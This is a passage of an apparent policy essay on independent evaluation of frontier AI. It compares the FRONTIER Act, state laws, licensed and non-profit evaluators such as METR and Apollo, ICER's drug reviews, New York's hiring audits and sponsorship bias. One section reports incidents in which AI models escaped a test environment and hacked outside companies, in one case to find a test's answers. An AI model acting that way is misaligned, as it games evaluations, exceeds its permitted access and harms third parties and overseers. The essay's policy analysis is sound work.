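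Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer guards its model files badly. By 15 March the developer must tell the IVO what it plans to do. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. If new information later overturns an IVO's conclusions, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report.

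The published version can leave out trade secrets, personal information, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety, national security or the developer's own protections against risk. The developer must describe and justify what it removes. Federal officials and the attorneys general of participating states can challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to rule. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can see the full report on request, but the public cannot obtain it under freedom of information law.

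If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, subject to a hearing if the developer requests one. A critical report that finds no such risk has much less force. The developer must say how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, but section 5 does not itself require it to adopt them or delay a release, though the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action. In Germany, by contrast, a poor rating from the G-BA directly affects the price that insurers will pay for a drug. An IVO's criticism would influence developers mainly through embarrassment and the fear of an emergency order.

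### The bill's progress

The bill's supporters include OpenAI, one of the companies it would regulate. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework for such verification so far. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" but wanted improvements, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects statements from members of Congress. Both organisations want a larger role for outside auditors, so their approval is unsurprising. In the accounting press, Germer (2026) was more sceptical. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time of the events and "truly independent verification".

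Congress had made little progress on the FRONTIER Act by the autumn. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for added language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In early September LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

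### Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois has moved faster. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit them each year. The act regulates the auditor's access, what the auditor must report, and how the developer keeps and publishes the results. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and employees who report violations are protected from retaliation.

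This is close to the yearly audit in the federal bill, without the layer of licensed IVOs above it. Illinois avoids building a licensing office but gives up the power to put a lenient auditor out of business. According to the official summary, violations can bring civil penalties, and private parties cannot sue under the act.

Two California bills proposed different parts of a licensing system. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get a defence against some injury claims. Certification would be voluntary. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, through which people could report misconduct. In Virginia, HB 797 concerned independent verification organizations.

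The federal bill could make much of this state activity irrelevant, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause is aimed at. If Congress passed the bill and the Under Secretary then wrote weak rules on conflicts of interest, states would have little room to write stronger ones.

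### Would evaluators compete by being lenient?

Under both the regulatory market and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses the firm that evaluates it. A firm that demands expensive changes may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Auditors of company accounts have long faced the same temptation to be lenient. If the maker of the imaginary lung drug could have picked its university team, it would have looked for one that already believed the drug kept working after the trial ended.

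Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and propose licensing to address it. Every licensed firm has to deliver the result the government demands, so in theory firms compete on cost and efficiency while quality stays fixed. A firm that lowers its standards to please a customer can lose its licence, and therefore all its customers. Rivals who lose business to such a firm have a reason to expose it. The government might also have to supervise only five or ten evaluators instead of a thousand companies.

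That last point doesn't apply well to the most advanced AI. Very few companies have spent $10 billion on AI development in three years, so the government might have to supervise about as many IVOs as developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of evaluators. Having so few IVOs would also weaken the threat to revoke a licence. If only three existed, closing one could leave a developer with nobody to assess it, so an official might well prefer to issue a warning.

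A bigger difficulty is knowing which firms should lose their licences. If private evaluators checked cars, the government could compare how often each evaluator's cars crashed. But disasters on the scale that the FRONTIER Act covers should be very rare, so a careless IVO and a careful one could both go years without one. The government would have to judge their methods directly, which requires the kind of experts it is short of, and that shortage was part of the appeal of private evaluators. Hadfield and Clark accept that licensing reduces the government's need for these experts but doesn't remove it.

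The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, so a second IVO could examine the same developer and officials could compare the results. The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protections. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. An IVO that stays silent to keep a client therefore risks its business, which gives it a real incentive to be strict as long as someone eventually discovers the problem.

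Hadfield and Clark's examples of failure are less encouraging. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability and had no formal government oversight. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator had the power to supervise but far too little money to do so properly. The FRONTIER Act would add the oversight that the rating agencies lacked, but it would also give IVOs similar protection from liability. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, since one disaster could bankrupt a small firm. But lawsuits can penalise an IVO even when officials are unwilling to act, and without them its accountability would depend almost entirely on licensing.

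Licensing would also give the administration power over private evaluators. The Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, could revoke a licence on grounds that leave room for judgment, such as that an IVO's methods had become obsolete. An administration that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments might use that power against an IVO whose findings it disliked. As an outside check, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report to Congress each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence from the AI industry. The report would not cover their independence from the officials who license them.

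## The case for evaluators outside both government and industry

An evaluator has to worry about losing its licence if an official can revoke it, or its contract if developers pay for the work. Some people would therefore give much of the work to non-profit organisations and universities, which can rely on donations and grants.

A donor-funded evaluator has no customers to lose by publishing a harsh report. No minister can remove its director or tell it to stop publishing, as the US administration did with CAISI. It can criticise a developer by name, as METR did in its 2026 reviews of Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that outside evaluations, including those by governments, often carry legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest and can choose which risks to examine.

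An evaluator outside both government and industry depends almost entirely on its reputation. Nobody has to hire it or obey it, so people pay attention only while they believe its findings. A commercial auditor, by contrast, may do well even if the public distrusts it, as long as its clients like it.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, added a political argument in September 2026. Several parts of the US government are fighting over who controls AI policy. If one of them builds a team of experts and then loses the fight, the experts lose their influence too, whereas an outside organisation can work for whoever wins. Leicht also wants evaluators to work permanently inside developers' offices, reading internal messages and questioning executives, which he thinks would be too intrusive for government officials to do.

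### A health agency that nobody has to obey

The United States has no national HTA agency, and its hundreds or even thousands of insurers and other payers make their own decisions about drugs. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) tries to fill the gap. It began in 2006 as a research programme at Harvard Medical School and is now an independent non-profit. Its president, Sarah Emond, described it in DIA Global Forum's *Inside ICER* as a body that "no one has to listen to".

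ICER usually reviews a drug around the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Its staff and the academics it hires compare the drug with existing treatments, build an economic model and publish a draft for comment. They also calculate a price benchmark, the range of prices at which the drug would be cost-effective. For two gene therapies for sickle cell disease, ICER put that range at $1.35 million to $2.05 million. Unlike NICE, ICER only suggests a fair price.

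One of three independent committees, based in California, the Midwest and New England, then discusses the report in public with doctors, patients and insurers. Each meets three or four times a year and votes on the evidence, according to ICER's *Engaging with Committees & Boards*. At a tense, day-long meeting in 2021, Biogen's officials defended Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug the FDA had just approved. All 15 committee members voted that the evidence of a health benefit was inadequate, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *Aduhelm Pros and Cons Debated at ICER Meeting* reported. A government agency might have found it harder to contradict both the manufacturer and the national regulator so openly.

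ICER's conflict-of-interest policy (ICER, 2025) bars voting members from working for health care companies, including insurers as well as manufacturers. A member's household may not have more than $25,000 in income or assets from one such company, or $50,000 from all of them together. Anyone with more than $1,000 from a company that makes the drug under review, or any other treatment for the same disease, must sit out that vote. These limits apply to the past twelve months and the next twelve.

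Outside academics who work on the assessments have a looser limit of $5,000 from the makers of the drug or its rivals. Doctors and patients who speak as experts have no limit but must disclose anything above $1,000. ICER therefore lets people with industry ties contribute what they know but keeps most of them from voting.

### Why insurers read the reports

Many payers can't afford to assess every new drug themselves. Emond told DIA Global Forum that the Veterans Administration, about three-quarters of private payers and more than half of state Medicaid departments use ICER's research. Insurers can use ICER's price benchmark to negotiate prices, and manufacturers can use it to argue for wider coverage. Regeneron gave ICER data on its eczema drug, publicly adopted the ICER price, and asked insurers to make the drug easy to get in return. Emond counts about a dozen such cases.

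These figures come from ICER's president, and using a report doesn't mean following it. Emond acknowledges that nobody is required to tell ICER how they use its work. The consultancy Trinity Life Sciences considered it unclear how much weight payers give the reports, so it surveyed them for *Assessing the Influence of ICER Reports*. ICER has also found many manufacturers charging more than its benchmark. Its 2025 report on new drugs concluded that 16 of the 23 it had reviewed were priced too high, according to *Price Isn't Value or Cost* (2026), FTI Consulting's critique of that report.

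ICER has an advantage that AI evaluators lack. Insurers save money when a drug's price falls, so they have a reason to act on a critical report. A company that buys access to an AI model bears very little of the risk that the model will help someone build a weapon, so it has much less reason to act on an evaluator's warning about that risk.

### Who pays for ICER

Philanthropy provides most of ICER's funding. ICER's *Financial Statements* (2025) lists 2024 revenue of $9.3 million, including $7.5 million in contributions. Manufacturers and insurers pay dues to its Policy Leadership Forum, which holds an annual summit and other discussions. ICER's *Policy Leadership Forum* page lists members including AstraZeneca, Merck and UnitedHealthcare, and states that dues don't fund reports or buy influence over them.

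The accounts support the first promise. Dues came to $476,325 in 2024, about 5% of revenue, and ICER spent $458,131 on the forum before overheads, which left almost nothing for assessments. ICER's *Independent Funding* page puts the forum's contributions at less than 25% of revenue, and another page puts them at less than 20%. Both statements are true, but neither commits ICER to a cap.

ICER also receives industry money beyond dues. It earned another $768,157 from subscriptions to a service that lets users explore its models, and the intended customers include manufacturers and insurers. ICER's *Current Supporters* for July 2025 to June 2026 includes the Pharmaceutical Care Management Association, which represents pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. ICER's conflict policy counts these companies as part of the industry. The list mixes grants with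 contracts, gifts and speaking fees, so the association's payment may have been small.

In March 2026, ICER began selling drug companies confidential advice on how to design their trials. It calls this "a completely separate workstream" from its assessments, and tells clients that buying advice makes a later review neither more nor less likely and won't affect that review's independence (ICER, 2026). When it first proposed the service, ICER pointed out that NICE and Canada's agency had offered such advice for years. The biotech analyst Ronny Gal objected that "it is very hard to not grow to like your clients" (Brennan, 2018, *ICER Plots Early Scientific Advice Program for Biopharma*). ICER replied that it would go ahead only in a way that preserved its independence.

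Early advice from ICER is a sensible way to get better trials, but ICER may now judge a drug whose maker followed that advice. A committee that found the trial inadequate would be criticising ICER's work as well as the company's. ICER's reputation was supposed to keep it honest, but companies can now also pay to be associated with that reputation, and one satisfied client has already praised the prestige of the ICER "brand".

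ICER depends most on a single donor, which it does not name in its accounts. That donor provided about 64% of revenue in 2024, or almost $6 million, up from 37% the year before. ICER ran a deficit of $2.1 million in 2023, and without the donor it could have paid for only about a third of its work in 2024. It also relied heavily on one donor in 2019, when the foundation of the billionaire John Arnold and his wife Laura supplied 69% of its funding, according to Advisory Board (2019). Their organisation, Arnold Ventures, remains a major supporter.

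### Attacks on ICER

Critics accuse ICER of working for insurers. InfluenceWatch's *Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER)*, a profile on a conservative website, objects to money from non-profits linked to insurers and argues that ICER's methods help insurers deny coverage. ICER points to its philanthropic funding. It has also checked whether insurers' coverage rules give patients fair access to drugs, a project described in Managed Healthcare Executive's *ICER to Start Evaluating Formularies and Drug Cost Sharing*.

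The most serious complaint about ICER's methods is that the QALY is unfair to disabled people. If a drug gives an extra year of life to someone whose disability puts their utility at 0.6, that year counts as 0.6 QALY, while the same year for someone in full health counts as a whole one. ICER responded with a second measure, the equal value of life years gained, which counts an added year the same for both patients. Emond says it is now ICER's primary measure. However, it gives a drug no extra credit for making the added year a healthy one.

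Some of the criticism is organised. BioNJ (2024), New Jersey's life sciences trade association, coached patients on how to comment on ICER's reports and advised them to emphasise discrimination. The discrimination complaint may still be right, and ICER did change its measure after talking to disability groups. ICER requires experts who review its drafts or speak at its meetings to disclose whether anyone else helped prepare their comments.

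### METR, Apollo Research and AVERI

METR is the AI evaluator closest to the donor-funded ideal. It began as a team within another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in 2023. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives some government money, from the UK AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

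METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it takes "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing access would disrupt more than its evaluations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that free access creates a conflicting incentive. At that time, METR also accepted donations from developers' employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out any donation made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. METR's conflict policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies.

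Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against the people using them, takes the opposite approach to money. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on that developer's evaluation. Apollo also refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Charging openly for a defined piece of work has some merit, since a gift can create a vaguer obligation.

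In January 2026 Apollo also left the charity that had sponsored it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing faster than a non-profit could easily meet. The venture firm 50Y led its first round of investment, and Apollo now has a separate team building products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents.

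To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first to hold the seat is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, a second seat will have the same role, but these directors would still be a minority. Apollo's published conflict rules, which predate the change, forbid grants and investments from a developer under evaluation but don't mention selling it monitoring software.

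Miles Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, leads the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its clearest contribution on independence is a set of rules that Brundage and colleagues proposed for all auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government, could withdraw accreditation from auditors that did not meet them. Apollo's four published conflict-of-interest rules do not include a waiting period.

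Evaluators have begun to write shared standards. Some have joined together in the AI Evaluator Forum, and METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to an evaluation standard called AEF-1. A voluntary standard like this can bind the evaluators that adopt it, but it can't require developers to give them access.

### Access, donors and friends

Lack of access is the biggest weakness of evaluators outside government and industry. ICER can review a drug even if the manufacturer objects, because the FDA requires trials and much of the evidence becomes public. A non-profit AI evaluator can test a released product, but it needs the developer's permission to see much else. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found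 that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered either case if the companies had kept quiet. Both promote licensed evaluators, so they have a stake in the argument, but the incidents support it.

Apollo Research concluded that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It also concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees. Supporters of non-profits reply that a government can require this access and leave the evaluating to non-profits. Leicht would prefer a law but thinks a request from the White House could work in the meantime, because developers are afraid to refuse. A request might get evaluators access quickly, but that access would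 depend on the administration's goodwill, and the evaluators would lose some of the independence from government that made them attractive.

Dependence on a few large donors is also a problem in AI. According to its *Our Funding* page, the non-profit research group Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026 alone. A donor usually has less to gain from a favourable result than a developer does, but can still influence which risks an evaluator studies and how much it can do. METR has many supporters, which gives it some protection if one leaves. Emond says ICER lacks the capacity to review every new drug. AI evaluators have the added expense of competing with developers for staff, and Barnes has described fundraising as a limit on METR's hiring.

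Rules about money do less to address friendships between evaluators and developers' safety teams. The two groups often know each other well, and Leicht counts this as an advantage because the safety teams might stop talking if government agents joined their meetings. He accepts that this familiarity also makes evaluators less likely to be tough on developers. He expects them to become tougher once developers can no longer choose whether to be evaluated. He also suggests rotating evaluators and creating more of them, but still calls social capture an open problem.

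ICER's committees offer a partial remedy that needs no new law. An AI evaluator could publish its analysis and let the developer respond at a public meeting. A panel of outsiders, with strict limits on their financial ties, could then vote on whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims. That way, the people who work with the developer every day would not make the final judgment.

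## The case against creating a standing evaluation body

Public institutes, licensed firms and non-profits are useful only if outsiders can judge a developer's safety claims. Some sceptics doubt that anyone can do this reliably yet. Others accept that outsiders find real problems, but think a permanent evaluator would give false reassurance, delay useful products or cost more than the alternatives.

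### Too early to certify anything

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accepted accounting rules that auditors use to check company accounts. Two teams can test the same model with different tasks and tools and reach different conclusions, so whether a model gets a safety certificate might depend heavily on which team tested it.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, asked for views on AI accountability. Its *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports objections from three American industry groups. The technology trade association TechNet thought it premature to require independent audits. The HRPA, a human resources group, objected that there were no mature, accepted standards for measuring bias in AI systems. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted industry to assess itself.

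In 2026 even people who favour outside assessment share some of these doubts. Brundage and colleagues think the most thorough kinds of audit are not yet feasible. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September, Miranda Bogen and two colleagues called for better assessment but warned that a badly built system could miss the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people".

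The main reply is that developers already use these immature tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Tests too weak for an outsider to rely on are also too weak for the developer. NTIA accepted that standards were scarce but still favoured requiring independent evaluations where the risk justified them, partly because a requirement would encourage people to build better ones.

The science of AI evaluation is immature, which is a good reason not to issue certificates, especially ones with legal effects. If a certificate protects a developer in court, as California's SB 813 proposed, a poor test could deprive victims of compensation. This objection is much weaker against an evaluator that reports what it tried, what it found and how sure it is, as IQWiG already does for drugs. But any permanent body might be reluctant to replace its early tests, and AI tests become outdated quickly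 as models improve.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City provides the best evidence that an audit law can give false comfort. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job candidates with certain software to have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum ratio.

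In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had published an audit. A year later, a public tracker listed only 25 companies that had ever posted an audit, and two of those had taken it down, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

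One reason so few employers published audits is that they decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including those made by people. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of the employers that published no audit may not have used such software at all, and the researchers could not tell which ones were breaking the law.

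Employers also had a legal reason not to publish their audit results. Publishing a low impact ratio would give evidence to anyone considering a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the maximum fine for ignoring the law, about $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said some clients had paid for an audit and then refused to post it.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that did appear were below 0.8, although auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Anyone who relied on the published audits would probably have thought hiring software fairer than it was. Few applicants can have been misled, since even trained students struggled to find the audits. The wider public was more likely to be falsely reassured. "It looks like we're regulating AI, when, in reality, so few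 companies comply," the journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service.

The city did little to correct this. Its consumer department waited for complaints and received two in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to a software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city has since promised improvements.

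Most of these failures come from the way New York designed its law. New York's employers have more room to exempt themselves than AI developers would have under the FRONTIER Act's numerical thresholds, and manufacturers cannot exempt their drugs from a NICE appraisal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York also let auditors decide how to examine the software and what evidence to collect. The law placed its duties on employers, who usually rent the software and can't give an auditor access to the model or its training data.

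### Patients who wait

Drug manufacturers have long argued that HTA keeps useful medicines from patients. Across the EU, a new medicine takes an average of 597 days to get from its licence to public funding, according to *The root causes of unavailability of innovative medicines and delay in access* (2026) by EFPIA, the European manufacturers' trade federation. National averages range from 158 days in Germany to 1,110 in Romania.

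*Impact of Market Access Delays on Time to Patient Access* (Crean, Parry and colleagues, 2026), an AstraZeneca study, followed five of the company's cancer drugs in Canada and five European countries. Patients waited an average of 17.7 months after approval. The HTA stage, from submission to outcome, averaged 10.2 months, more than half of the wait. The researchers multiplied the number of new patients each year by the length of the delay and the extra survival the drug offers, and estimated an average loss of 3,391 years of life per drug in each country.

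That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every eligible patient would have received the drug at once and leaves out the patients whose care the health service would have cut to pay for it. The study also shows that much of the delay can come after the assessment. In France, HTA took about two months, and public funding took another 27 months, largely because of price negotiations.

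Companies cause some of the delay. For drugs that eventually got public funding, 36% of the wait came before the company had applied, according to EFPIA's *European Access Hurdles Portal* (2026). On average across 30 countries, companies had not yet applied for 39% of the new drugs in the survey. One reason is that some countries base their prices on those paid elsewhere, so manufacturers apply first in richer countries to avoid setting a low price that others will copy.

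Belgium's public health insurer, NIHDI (2026), answered the industry's figures with its own. It reported an average wait of 573 days, including 196 before the company first applied and 145 when the process was suspended, for example while the company answered an assessment report or negotiated a contract. NIHDI concluded that more than half of the wait was outside the authorities' control. It has an interest in that conclusion because it pays for the drugs, and both sides share responsibility for slow negotiations. But Claessens et al. (2025) also found that when Belgium did not fund a drug, the most common reason lay with the company.

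None of these figures shows how long patients would have waited without HTA. Büssgen and Stargardt (2022), in *Does health technology assessment compromise access to pharmaceuticals?*, came closer to estimating this by studying Germany, which made assessment compulsory for new drugs in 2011. They measured the delay between a drug's first launch anywhere in the world and its launch in Germany, before and after the change, and compared the trend with that in five other countries. The German delay fell from 17 months to just under 10, but delays elsewhere fell faster. They estimated that the new system made the German delay about 4.3 months longer than it would otherwise have been.

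The estimate is uncertain. The difference was two months when Germany was compared with Britain alone, and could easily have been due to chance. A critic argued that slower countries had more room to improve. Büssgen and Stargardt (2023) replied that delays had been falling at a similar rate in Germany and the comparison countries before 2011. The share of new drugs on sale in Germany also rose, from 82% to 90%, so the system does not seem to have driven many drugs away.

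German insurers pay for a new drug from the day it goes on sale, while IQWiG is still assessing it. Any extra delay must therefore come mainly from companies choosing to launch later. An AI developer could likewise hold back a model from a country with a strict evaluator, even if the evaluator had no power to block its release.

Delay would hurt AI developers more than it hurts drug companies, because four months can be most of the time before a model's successor arrives. Any evaluator that must approve a model before release will cause some delay, however well it is designed. An evaluator that works alongside the developer and reports regularly, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, can avoid most of it. But evaluating after release is dangerous in a different way. German insurers can negotiate a lower price if a drug works less well than hoped, but nobody can undo an attack that a released model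 has helped someone carry out. For the most serious risks, some delay may be justified.

### What developers know about their own models

Developers' staff train the models, see them fail and know which results to distrust. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, concluded in a 2025 report that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" this internal work. It added that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that results are hard to compare without technical standards.

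The report also gives good reasons to bring in outsiders. When they repeat a developer's tests, they often find mistakes in how the developer ran them, biased scoring, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a question. They can also try methods the developer did not think of, and they may know more than the developer about classified fields such as weapons.

Repeating a test properly can require a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum says are often difficult to provide. Reviewing documents is easier, but documents describe how safeguards are meant to work and may not show how well those safeguards withstand attack. This objection applies to any external evaluator, because outsiders will always have less experience with a model than the people who built it.

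Developers' knowledge of their own models is a reason to keep internal testing, which hardly anyone wants to abolish. NICE also relies on what a manufacturer knows about its own drug, but it still has a university team check the manufacturer's case.

The main disagreement is over who controls the assessment. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, based on when they expect the results to be most informative. A developer could then avoid scrutiny on questions it would rather not raise. Its expertise justifies having its staff explain the system to assessors, but it doesn't justify letting them decide what assessors examine.

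### Disclosure, lawsuits and insurance

Some critics think government could get most of the benefit of a standing evaluator without creating one. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and others suggested that companies should assess their own systems instead. The expense matters to a small employer with one hiring tool, but much less to a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI, since even a $1 million audit would equal 0.1% of that spending.

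Disclosure is the cheapest alternative. The law makes companies publish information and leaves customers, journalists and investors to act on it. New York's experience suggests this may achieve little when ordinary people have to do the work. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for each audit, and none of the 13 distinct reports they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. People at risk from a dangerous AI model may not be its customers, in which case they can't protect themselves by choosing another product. Disclosure is more useful to experts, but they still need a way to check whether what the developer publishes is true.

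Liability requires less judgment from officials in advance. If developers have to pay for the harm their models cause, they have a reason to look for the cheapest effective precautions, and they know their systems best. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the harm, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

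Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. *Null Compliance* describes this as deliberate ignorance, noting that an employer who never audits its software has no damaging results for a court to see. A developer facing large claims might similarly avoid testing for a danger it suspects. Compulsory evaluation would make such avoidance harder. The law could also protect companies that report problems promptly, though too much protection would remove the incentive to fix them.

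A legal requirement to carry insurance could give developers some incentive to be careful before anything goes wrong. Insurers could charge careful developers less and refuse to cover reckless ones. But insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and they have almost no such records for AI catastrophes, so they would have to inspect developers' models and practices or pay someone else to do it. Insurance might therefore replace a public evaluation body, but it would still require evaluators, chosen and paid by insurers rather than by developers or the state.

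## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Insurers, like developers and governments, would want something from the evaluators they paid. An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses it, and whether the result affects its payment.

A manufacturer pays NICE for an appraisal but can't choose a more sympathetic agency instead. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it sees a developer's internal records only if the developer grants access. A fixed fee protects an auditor only until the contract comes up for renewal, when a dissatisfied client can hire someone else.

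### Company money and cost-effectiveness studies

Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, compared company-funded studies with other studies, using 8,192 published analyses from a Tufts University registry, covering 1976 to 2021. Drug, device and biotechnology companies had paid for all or part of 2,437 of them.

Of the company-funded studies, 78.1% put a treatment's cost below $50,000 per QALY, against 65.4% of the others. Only 7.3% of the company-funded studies found that the treatment cost more than $150,000 per QALY, or that it cost more and worked less well than the alternative, against 19.2% of the others. After adjusting for disease and study design, Xie and Zhou found that company funding roughly doubled the odds of a result below $50,000 and more than tripled the odds of one below $150,000.

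They also looked at the 5,877 studies in which the treatment worked better than the alternative but cost more. The cost per QALY was 33% lower in the company-funded ones (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). A gap that size could decide an appraisal. If an independent team put the imaginary lung drug at £33,000 per QALY, a figure a third lower would be about £22,000, below NICE's threshold range.

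The 33% doesn't measure how far a company skews any particular estimate, because companies may pay for studies mainly when they expect a good result and may not publish the disappointing ones. Xie and Zhou also could not check whether each study had compared the drug with the right alternative. Their comparison group is not entirely neutral either. It includes studies that did not name a funder and studies funded by governments and health care organisations, some of which save money when a drug looks like poor value.

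One result suggests that the money affects the analysis. Xie and Zhou found a clear gap among studies based on economic models, but no significant gap among those based on patient data from a clinical trial. Analysts have more choices to make in a model, such as how long to assume a drug's benefit lasts. If companies had simply funded studies of better drugs, the gap should have appeared in both groups. However, only about a tenth of the studies were based on trials, according to *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, so a gap there would have been harder to detect.

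The company-funded studies were also more likely than the others to score above 5 out of 7 on the registry's quality scale, so a reader checking for obvious flaws might trust them more. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review, reported that every company-funded study found the sponsor's drug to be good value, even against competing statins. It is hard to see how all the rival companies could have been right, even allowing for differences in patients and prices.

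An AI evaluation involves at least as many choices as an economic model does, including which tasks to use and what score counts as dangerous. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could make those choices in ways that produce a reassuring result, without falsifying anything.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board certified the auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

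But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For each of the others, the researchers picked an auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned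 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

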